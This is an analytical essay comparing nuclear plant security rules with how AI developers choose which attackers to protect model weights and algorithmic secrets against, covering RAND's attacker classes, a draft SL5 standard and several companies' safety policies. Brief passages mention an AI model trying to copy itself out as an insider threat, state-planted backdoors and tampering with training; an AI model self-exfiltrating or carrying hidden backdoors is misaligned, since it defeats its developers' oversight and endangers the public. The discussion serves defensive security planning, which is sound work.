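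The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) puts the saving at about half the resources previously needed. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that he expects the exercises to become more realistic because plant staff know their buildings better than the NRC does.

He has a point, since real attackers with an insider's help would also know the buildings. But the plant staff's knowledge makes an exercise harder only if they are willing to use it against their own defenses.

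Lyman calls the decision "legally dubious" because he reads the 2005 law on mock attacks as requiring the NRC to run them. The law also calls for reducing conflicts of interest, which is hard to reconcile with letting a plant organize the attack on itself. Lyman writes that the NRC's staff never gave the commissioners this option, but Nuclear News describes the phaseout as one of the staff's recommendations. He estimates that 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year, which is far better than before 2001 but suggests that the tests still reveal faults.

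The June proposal would require less practice for guards, even though the best argument for exercises run by plants was that guards would get more. The number of tactical drills would fall from four a year to two. Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year, although the plant would still hold at least one annually. The NRC justifies these reductions by citing the good record of existing training programs. It has asked the public whether the reductions should also apply to new licensees, which have no such record.

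### Savings and objections

NRC Chairman Ho Nieh, quoted in Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026), said that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies and that the new ones would focus on credible risks without compromising security. The NRC estimates that the whole rule, including the changes to drug testing, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Both figures cover the same changes. They differ because economists count future money as worth less than present money, and the lower figure discounts it at 7% a year while the higher one uses 3%.

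Almost all of the savings would go to the industry, and the NRC would save less than $7 million. This fits Lyman's complaint, in the Union of Concerned Scientists press release, that the rule's "clear objective" is to save owners money on security. But the split does not prove that the money is well spent now, and some requirements the NRC would drop, such as a fixed lighting level, look outdated because thermal cameras are available.

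The estimated savings are $45 million to $52 million a year for the whole country, which is surprisingly little. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so ten responders require about 50. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, a plant that replaced all ten responders with local police would save $5 million a year, and about ten such plants would account for the entire estimate. The NRC therefore seems to expect few plants to go that far. If it is right, the rule would reduce protection at existing plants less than Lyman fears. If many plants replaced their guards, both the savings and the loss of protection would be larger than the estimate suggests. The summary published with the proposal includes no figure for any change in the risk of sabotage.

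Lyman worries most about the combined effect of the proposal and other changes the NRC made in the same year. The agency abolished the security office it had created after September 11, gave some security inspections to resident inspectors without specialized training, and decided to stop leading mock attacks. Each change might be tolerable alone, and he admits that their cumulative effect is hard to predict. But a rule that gives plants more freedom to design their own defenses makes it more important to test whether those defenses work, and the NRC is cutting its own testing at the same time.

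The NRC had not issued the final rule by early December 2026. The executive order's deadline was November 23, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), and in February the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) still listed the security rule for that day. By September the expected date had moved to January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). If the NRC publishes the rule on that date and keeps its proposed schedule, the rule would take effect on February 11, and licensees would have until July 11 to comply.

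## Which attackers AI developers plan to keep from model weights, 2024 to 2026

No regulator gives AI developers a design basis threat, so each company decides which thieves to protect its models from. Much of the vocabulary for these decisions comes from a RAND report on securing model weights (2024). RAND also studied robbers and bombers for Sandia in the 1970s.

Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the expense of training, and running the copy costs little. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also escape the developer's monitoring and could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall copies that have spread. RAND counts at least one case, arguably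 two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets. They take up terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. Few employees need to read the whole file. By contrast, a model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill in, is small enough for an engineer to remember.

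### Five classes of attackers

RAND sorts operations against AI developers into five classes by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The figures are upper limits for a single operation:

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | What the paired level should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 can likely thwart them |
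| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders have fewer resources but significant access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
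| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them |

The classes describe operations rather than organizations, so the same intelligence service can fall in OC4 for most of its operations and in OC5 for those its government considers important enough. RAND groups a resentful senior researcher with a gang of ten hackers in OC3, although they have little in common, because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

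The promises in the last column get weaker toward the bottom, and even a promise of SL4 offers less protection than it may seem to, because a company can thwart nearly every OC4 attack and still lose its weights. According to RAND, a top cyber power can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each operation against a well-defended company independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

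The budgets can also mislead, because a state that has already developed a hacking tool for other targets can reuse it at little cost. The cost of developing an attack from scratch is therefore a poor guide to who can afford it.

### How RAND judged what each class could do

RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine groups, from hacking to bribery and armed break-ins. It included a method if there was evidence that somebody had used it, if several experts testified to secret uses, or if most experts thought it likely to emerge. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and six were government security specialists.

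The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each rating was for one operation by the most able attackers in the class against an average technology company with only SL1 defenses. RAND then settled on a rough average, disregarding experts who called something infeasible that attackers in that class had already done.

The ratings helped determine the security levels. A defense first appears at the lowest level whose paired attackers score above 1 on the method it counters. If a method scores 1 for the first three classes and 3 for OC4, the defense against it first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND adjusted the results in further consultations, partly to give each level backup defenses.

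The experts agreed most about weak attackers and ordinary hacking. They disagreed most about states, and about physical, supply chain and human methods, so the ratings are least reliable for the attackers that matter most. RAND thinks the ratings may well be too low. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Protecting ideas as well as weights

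A company could keep its weights safe and still lose the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's levels to these methods. It cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given language ability about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which thieves can use at once, a stolen training method helps only thieves who have the chips and engineers to apply it, but it can then improve every model they build.

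The team consulted 20 experts and listed 44 methods of attack, six of which apply only to ideas. The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party. They judged several methods feasible even for amateurs because those methods rely on the defender's carelessness, such as leaving passwords exposed.

The main defense is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At level 2, staff informally share research only with those who need it. Level 3 makes this a formal system, with labeled documents and monitoring of insiders. Level 4 adds networks cut off from the internet, strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships. At level 5, staff would need government-style vetting, could not work remotely and might live on site. A company can choose different levels for different secrets, such as level 4 for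 its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

### The first SL5 standard

RAND's levels come with sample lists of defenses but are not a standard a company could build to. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to write one for the highest level. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every requirement.

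The draft assumes OC5 attackers. The defenders must protect the weights of the most capable models, the research behind them, and the data going in and out. They must also prevent tampering and disruption, which RAND's 2024 report left aside. These are the main requirements:

- **Network.** The protected network has no connection to outside networks. Weights stay in "weight enclaves" inside it, each within a single facility, where only tested and cryptographically signed code can run.
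- **Exits.** A physical limit on the rate at which data can leave an enclave slows theft even if every other defense fails.
- **Buildings.** Rooms follow US intelligence standards for handling secrets, with continuous walls, radio shielding and no wireless devices.
- **Chips.** Processors keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip, so that an attacker who controls the surrounding computer cannot read them.
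- **People.** Only staff with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter protected areas unescorted, and at least two must be present. Critical operations on the weights also need two people's approval.
- **Supplies.** Staff inspect hardware for tampering and hold outside data in a separate area until it has passed screening.

The limit on how fast data can leave relies on the weights being large. If a model took up two terabytes and an enclave let out 100 kilobytes per second, copying the model would take about 231 days. The same limit does almost nothing to protect ideas, because a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take a tenth of a second to copy.

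Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough against a state that plants or recruits employees, and they know of no reliable way to detect poisoned data. Some of the chip features they want don't exist in commercial products, and vendors need years to add them. If encrypted links between distant sites prove too weak, companies may have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model at several sites.

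A model that serves customers over the internet cannot run on a network with no outside connections. The draft is mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, and it expects such models to earn more from research inside the company than from customers. SL5 may therefore suit a company's unreleased research models better than its products. The draft also counts an AI system as a kind of insider if the system tries to copy itself out, but it leaves specific defenses against this to later versions of the draft.

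### What Anthropic excluded in 2025 and what came next

Anthropic formerly defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with required protections. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company first applied ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4. The ASL-3 security requirements covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programs that attack widely without a specific target. They did not cover states that specifically targeted the company, nor roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

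The same month, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 covers. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. ASL-3 therefore covered fewer insiders than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders.

Anthropic said the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought people were more likely to get such a model through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they added little to the risk. The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not patch that leak as it could a jailbreak.

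In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped defining future levels by fixed lists of controls. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect as version 3.4 on July 8. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Recommendation for the industry | Attackers in the recommendation |
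|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Individuals and fairly small teams |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3 protections, for more uses | Roughly SL4 | Well-funded and well-staffed groups |
| Replace all of the company's researchers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Ambitious security research; AI analysis of logs from all critical development work | Roughly SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive | Groups backed by top-tier states; insiders with the most access |

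The insiders excluded in 2025 therefore appear again, but in the column that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Its own plan for the most capable models includes research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but Anthropic does not promise to have that security by a given date or before it trains a given model.

The last row also contains a mismatch. The recommendation is that no group, even one backed by a top-tier state, should become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Yet RAND designed SL4 for a state's routine operations and SL5 for its top priorities, and a model that can automate AI research would presumably be a top priority. Anthropic leaves room for stronger security by saying that it should match the strongest plausible attackers. It would exclude attackers who follow a credible safety regime themselves,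 so a treaty could reduce the number of attackers that security must withstand.

Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic clearly leads in building a model that can automate research, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor close to building such a model can already make that case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions. Either promise could in effect require SL4, but Anthropic decides whether the conditions apply.

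*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If Anthropic paused to improve its protections, less careful companies might take the lead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company now promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. He is right that this gives outsiders less to check. A fixed list of controls is easier to verify, though it can become outdated.

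### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels more directly, and RAND's definitions list the attackers for each level. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 once AI substantially speeds up AI development, and SL4 once a model can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. The company says these recommendations work best if the whole industry adopts them. None of them reaches SL5, so they don't cover top-priority state operations.

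The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon reaches the High threshold, so OpenAI must protect it under a security standard that lists practices such as access controls, monitoring and outside audits. The standard does not specify which class of attacker these practices must stop, so OpenAI neither promises nor rules out protection against states. If a model is on course to reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, but it must say so publicly and must not add meaningfully to the risk.

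The companies disagree most about how to protect models that could help people make weapons. For a model that helps novices make known biological weapons, Google DeepMind calls for SL2, Anthropic for ASL-3 protections and OpenAI for its High standard. These standards differ, although the public would face much the same danger whichever company lost its weights.

### The security goal in Europe

European Union law partly governs these choices. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which generally means the most capable ones. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

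Under the code, each developer sets a security goal that specifies the attackers its defenses should stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for states, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do. The developer must then put in place defenses that meet the goal.

The code does not name states as a separate group of attackers or define how capable an insider the developer must plan for. A company that expects state attackers must include them, but the company itself first decides which attackers to expect. American reactor owners, by contrast, have been explicitly exempt from defending against enemy states since 1967.

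The European Commission's AI Office supervises the system. Signatories send it their full safety frameworks, while the public may get only a summary. The duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their sale and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore challenge a goal that leaves out an obvious attacker. The law sets no minimum class of attacker, so a challenge would depend on what "adequate" means for a particular model.

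### How well protected the weights are now

Most public evidence about actual protection comes from the companies. Anthropic (2026) has published the controls it planned for ASL-3, including approval by several people for temporary access to weights, a ban on unapproved software on employees' computers, fake weights to reveal intruders, and searches for listening devices. These measures should make theft considerably harder for criminals, but the list is not evidence of how well they work together.

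Outsiders can learn little more from the later documents. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) omits some details of current protections to avoid helping attackers. By April 2026 the company had begun two of its ambitious security research projects. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) counts weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own AI systems. Anthropic's policy also requires outside review, which would be better evidence than the company's own account, when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

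Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have many of the measures in the two lowest levels for protecting ideas, and could probably start on the third. Thiergart and colleagues are working toward SL5 in 2028 or 2029. Together with Anthropic's exclusions, these plans and estimates suggest that leading companies have been planning mainly for criminals and less determined states. The evidence is weak for any particular company, because a company with better defenses might keep them secret.

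### Whether to aim for protection against states

People who want SL5 early argue that a model able to speed up AI research would be among the most valuable things a spy could steal. *The Checklist*, an essay on what AI safety will require, proposed securing early versions of such AI against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. A commenter replied that this would be roughly SL4 and too weak, because the essay also predicted that the weights would become one of the most sought-after resources in the world. If that prediction is right, the objection is hard to answer, because a state that would spend $1 billion on a theft is an OC5 attacker by RAND's definition.

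The most common doubt is whether a company can protect its model weights from states. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cited RAND's view that robust protection against states was not currently possible and would need help from national security agencies. Companies cannot vet employees as thoroughly as a government can or easily learn what foreign spies are planning. The Task Force agrees that governments may have to help. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which would require them to start on buildings and chips now but not to work under SL5 rules yet. People who doubt that SL5 is feasible today can still support that preparation.

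The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly accepted that defending against states required strong security, and that it would slow research and damage a company's culture. They disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth that harm. People from traditional cybersecurity tended to question expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while people from intelligence mostly considered them essential. The intelligence experts have probably seen more of the attacks these measures are meant to stop, but they are also used to workplaces that put secrecy before speed.

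If three companies have equally capable models and only one reaches SL5, a state can steal the weights from one of the other two. The protected company has then paid the full cost of SL5 but done little to keep the state from getting a model that capable. This is a good argument for a common standard, but a poor one for leaving every company at SL3.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit the value of secrecy. RAND sees no point in guarding copies of a model that is already public, and the EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one can be downloaded. If open models catch up with a stolen model in six months, the thief gains at most a six-month lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests, although it reportedly used about a tenth of the computing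 power. The gap in total spending was probably smaller, because DeepSeek's published figure left out the cost of earlier research and analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million.

However, a six-month lead could matter more once AI speeds up research. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and better algorithms together improve AI development ninefold in a year, so a six-month lead amounts to a threefold improvement. If progress doubled in speed, the yearly improvement would be 81-fold, and a six-month lead would amount to a ninefold improvement. Open models might also fall further behind if their developers could not automate research as effectively.

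The argument from open models also applies only to theft. An attacker who secretly altered a model during training could affect everyone who relied on it, even if a similar model were free to download. SL5 is meant to prevent that kind of tampering as well as theft.

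## What nuclear experience can and cannot teach about choosing attackers for AI

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas about securing AI by comparing nuclear regulation with the security rules for other American industries, including chemicals, electricity and health care. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

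Several ideas about AI security come from the nuclear case. A radioactive release would mostly harm people outside the company that runs the plant, so the company may spend less on security than the public would want. Licensing also gives a regulator unusual power. A defense contractor that finds the security rules too burdensome can give up classified work, but a nuclear plant cannot operate without its NRC license, which the agency can suspend or revoke. The NRC also uses licensees' own reports to decide where to inspect more closely, and it publishes violations.

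Mitch and colleagues are cautious about the comparison because there is little precedent to show how a security failure at an AI company could do great harm to society. They also found too little public data to tell which industry's rules produce the best security. Their study is therefore a good source of ideas for organizing regulation, but weak evidence that any of them would work for AI.

They set out four options without choosing one: mandatory federal standards, a federal authorization for companies that sell to the government, an industry certification scheme, and voluntary cooperation. The mandatory standards would need an act of Congress. They would sort developers by the computing power used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations:

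| Operations used in training | Main duties |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ | Defend against states; undergo regular audits and government hacking tests |
| 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Plan for a baseline set of defenses; undergo yearly audits |
| Fewer than 10²³ | Register the model and certify that the baseline is in place |

For repeated or severe violations, the regulator could suspend training. Fines for critical failures would start at $10 million.

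Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, also uses nuclear precedents in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He cites the NRC's rules to support exempting staff screening from parts of employment law. He also wants the government to own highly secure AI data centers, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, and run them with private partners, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

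Neither work discusses the design basis threat, so any lessons about choosing attackers have to come from the nuclear record. Some of the works' recommendations support those lessons, and others conflict with them.

### Rating the danger and choosing the attacker separately

Nuclear regulators rank the material in one document and describe the potential thieves in another. Mitch and colleagues' mandatory option would use one number, the amount of computation used in training, for both. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would count as high risk, and for that reason alone its developer would have to plan for attacks by states.

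That number will soon be out of date. If the computing power needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, as in the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. The new model could do the same things, but its developer would no longer have to plan for attacks by states. Conversely, thieves may have little interest in a very large model once a better one is free to download.

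However, the danger an AI model poses is closely linked to who would try to steal it. A state wants a model because it is capable, so a danger rating may predict the thief fairly well. A single number is also quick to check and leaves less room for bargaining. These are good reasons to give each danger rating a default attacker, but not to make the default final. If the Department of Energy had been required to choose attackers in a separate decision, it would have had to explain in 2003 why it assumed smaller groups at some sites where thieves might have set off a nuclear device.

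### Deciding who handles stronger attackers

The IAEA makes governments primarily responsible for attackers above the DBT. An AI company that plans for SL4 leaves out a state's top-priority operations, and it is unclear which government body would have to stop them. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single lead agency. People they interviewed complained that the number of federal contacts was confusing.

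Governments could contribute information and staff screening that companies lack. One interviewee from industry said that officials share too much technical data that companies can find themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much security they need. A former federal program that checked people at chemical plants against a terrorist watchlist identified at least ten with suspected links to terrorism. Screening staff at AI companies would be harder, because a full security clearance requires US citizenship and many AI researchers are foreign. More limited checks on foreigners would need new legal authority.

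A government can also accept responsibility without being able to do much. The NRC counted on other agencies to deal with airliners but did not say how soon a fighter jet would arrive. A theft of model weights would be even harder to stop, since it may be over before any agency hears of it. The company might also do no more than its own share because the government is responsible for the rest.

The government should therefore mostly take on duties that it can carry out beforehand and that others can check. For example, it could promise to screen an employee within six weeks, or to warn a company within a day of learning that a state has targeted it. Such promises would be easier to keep than a promise to stop foreign spies, though less impressive.

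### Who should choose the attacker

GAO found that the NRC's consultations in 2003 had given the nuclear industry an opportunity to influence the DBT. AI developers have much more freedom because they decide for themselves which attackers to defend against, although the European Commission can now challenge their choice. Developers' interests differ from the public's. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime.

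Mitch and colleagues cite evidence from other industries. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but audits in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. This shows that companies may not follow rules unless someone checks, which is a separate problem from who writes the rules. The electricity industry is a closer parallel, because an industry-led group wrote the grid's cybersecurity standards. A federal review found that those standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organization.

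Government regulators can be slow. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. An agency that slow would be badly suited to overseeing AI, and it might not understand the systems it regulated.

Anyone who pays for the defenses, whether a company or a government, has a reason to assume weaker attackers. The Department of Energy had this conflict of interest with its "funding basis threat" of 2003, and the same problem could arise at Nevo's government-owned data centers if the department paying for the defenses also decided how strong an attacker to assume. It would be better for the company to explain its systems and costs, for intelligence agencies to describe the threat, and for a separate body to choose which attackers to defend against and record its reasons.

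### Testing against the chosen attacker

Before 2001, mock attacks exposed weaknesses at nearly half of the nuclear plants tested, and AI companies' defenses may have similar hidden weaknesses. Nevo wants the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA to test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them. The agencies would use software flaws unknown to the defenders, break into buildings and trick employees. In some tests they would start with an employee's credentials.

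Mitch and colleagues also see advantages in government testers, who can use classified intelligence and run longer tests. A federal team spent eight months testing one civilian agency's defenses, while commercial tests usually last two or three months. Hacking tests have an advantage over mock gunfights because testers usually don't warn the defenders, so the company can find out whether its staff would act on an alarm on an ordinary night, which guards at Y-12 failed to do.

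But no test can match the strongest attackers. An OC5 operation might involve 1,000 people for three years, or 3,000 person-years. A team of 20 testers working for eight months would put in about 13 person-years, less than half a percent of that. If the testers failed to steal the weights, a state might still succeed. Intelligence agencies may also be reluctant to use their best tools in a test, and companies may not want government hackers in their networks.

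Testers can make up part of the difference by skipping the stages that would take a real attacker longest. For instance, they could start with an administrator's password and a device already inside the building, then see whether the remaining defenses hold. If they get through, the company knows it has a problem, but a failed attempt is evidence only about attackers the testers could realistically imitate.

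### Reviewing the choice when attackers improve

The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months, which would have been too slow for cyberattacks in late 2026. On November 3, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible surge in cyber incidents. Experts had not yet seen exploitation of software flaws rise to match the number being discovered, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

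Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had begun using AI agents with software originally designed for testing defenses. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools, Artex.

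AI changes what a given number of people with a given budget can achieve, which matters for any company that uses RAND's classes. If AI agents let a lone OC2 attacker do the work of ten people, the attacker still has an OC2 budget but something closer to an OC3 workforce. A company that promised in 2025 to stop OC2 attackers may therefore face much stronger ones under the same policy.

The NCSC's findings are also a good reason not to revise the assumed attacker. None of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave the agents no ability that a typical attacker would have lacked. The attacks were easy to detect, though that may change, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. On this evidence, many organizations should fix their basic defenses before they worry about a new class of attacker. AI developers presumably have better defenses than most organizations, so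 attacks on badly protected ones reveal little about the attackers that developers need to fear.

Evidence of a larger change appeared a week later. Two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though it contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

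Frequent revisions can be expensive, and plans for secure buildings and chips take years to carry out. But a company can review its choice of attackers every quarter without rebuilding each time. It could change its schedule for software updates quickly, for example, and reconsider its buildings less often. Nevo's plan would help because it would develop the tools for SL5 before anyone decided to use all of them.

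### How stealing weights differs from stealing plutonium

If regulators copied the 1967 exemption for enemy states into rules for model weights, they would leave out the thieves most likely to succeed. The NRC's private-guard standard is also a weaker reason to exclude states for AI than for nuclear plants. A plant's private guards cannot have anti-aircraft missiles, but an AI company may encrypt its weights and disconnect its networks as thoroughly as it likes. The company lacks a government's intelligence about foreign spies, and American law generally forbids it to hack back. Its other limits are mostly technical and financial, and better technology could reduce them.

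A nuclear operator can discover that plutonium has been stolen by weighing what remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, mentions an engineer who left Google with over 500 documents about chip design. Google could not have discovered a theft like that by counting its own files.

Nuclear rules that depend on recovering stolen material are a poor model for AI, because police who seize one copy of stolen weights cannot know how many others exist. These rules include the NRC's standard for Category II material and the Department of Energy's strategy of catching thieves on their way out. The department's effort to keep material in fewer places is a better model, and a company can delete spare copies of its weights far more cheaply than a government can move plutonium.

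Attackers who storm a reactor may die or go to prison if they fail, so they are unlikely to try again. Hackers can attack from abroad and try again the next day. If a company faced 100 independent attempts in a year and wanted to keep the chance of having its weights stolen below 5%, each attempt could have at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, because both sides learn from them, but a score for a single attack is still not enough to judge the risk. Repeated attacks do let the company study real attempts, which nuclear regulators in the 1970s could not do.

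The danger of a model can also change after its release, unlike that of a kilogram of plutonium. Users may discover new abilities, or better tools may let the same model do more. Nevo suggests keeping small secure facilities ready for models that turn out to need protection after training. But stronger protection cannot undo an earlier theft. A company should therefore protect a new model according to what it might plausibly be able to do, even though this will sometimes mean protecting it more than necessary.

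An AI model, unlike plutonium, could help someone steal it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on AI companies' security, warns that a model used inside a company could itself become an insider threat.

### One model and three attackers

A hypothetical company has a model that could help people with basic training make a known biological weapon. Evaluators rate it dangerous enough to need protection. Its weights take up one terabyte, and no free model can do the same. A gang of ten hackers wants to sell the model, one of the company's engineers wants to publish it, and a foreign intelligence service is willing to spend a year and $10 million to get it.

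The danger rating is the same in every row of this table, but the duties depend on which attackers the company has to stop:

| Company must stop | Company's duties | Government's duties |
|---|---|---|
| The gang | Install updates quickly, restrict access to the weights and hire outside testers | Warn the company about gangs, investigate thefts, and deal with the engineer and the foreign service |
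| The gang and the engineer | Also require two people to approve access, limit how fast data can leave and review the logs every week | Warn about gangs, investigate thefts, help screen staff and deal with the foreign service |
| All three | Also inspect hardware for tampering, isolate the most sensitive systems and watch for employees recruited by spies | Warn about gangs and spies, investigate thefts, help screen staff, test the defenses and deal with stronger state operations |

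The first row is hard to justify because the government cannot watch a company's engineers on the company's behalf. Nuclear regulators have included insiders in the design basis threat from the start, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

The choice between the second and third rows is more difficult. Suppose the company limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second. Copying the weights would then take about 116 days, long enough for 16 weekly log reviews. If each review has a 20% chance of spotting the engineer's copying, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.80¹⁶, or about 97%. The foreign service is better at disguising its traffic, so suppose each review has only a 2% chance of catching it. As with the invented reactor, the defenses are the same, but the chance of discovery falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%.

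Now suppose the government learns that the foreign service has approached two employees. This is a good reason to choose the third row, but the company says it needs 18 months to put the defenses in place, the same time the NRC gave nuclear plants to meet its 2003 orders. A plant that got through that period without an attack was then better protected, whereas this company might have its weights stolen in the third month without knowing it. The company would need to move the model to a more secure facility in the meantime, or delete the weights.

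If the regulator still chooses the second row because the third would cost too much, it should record that reason and name the agency that will deal with the foreign service. If no agency can, choosing the second row means accepting a high risk that the foreign service will get the model.
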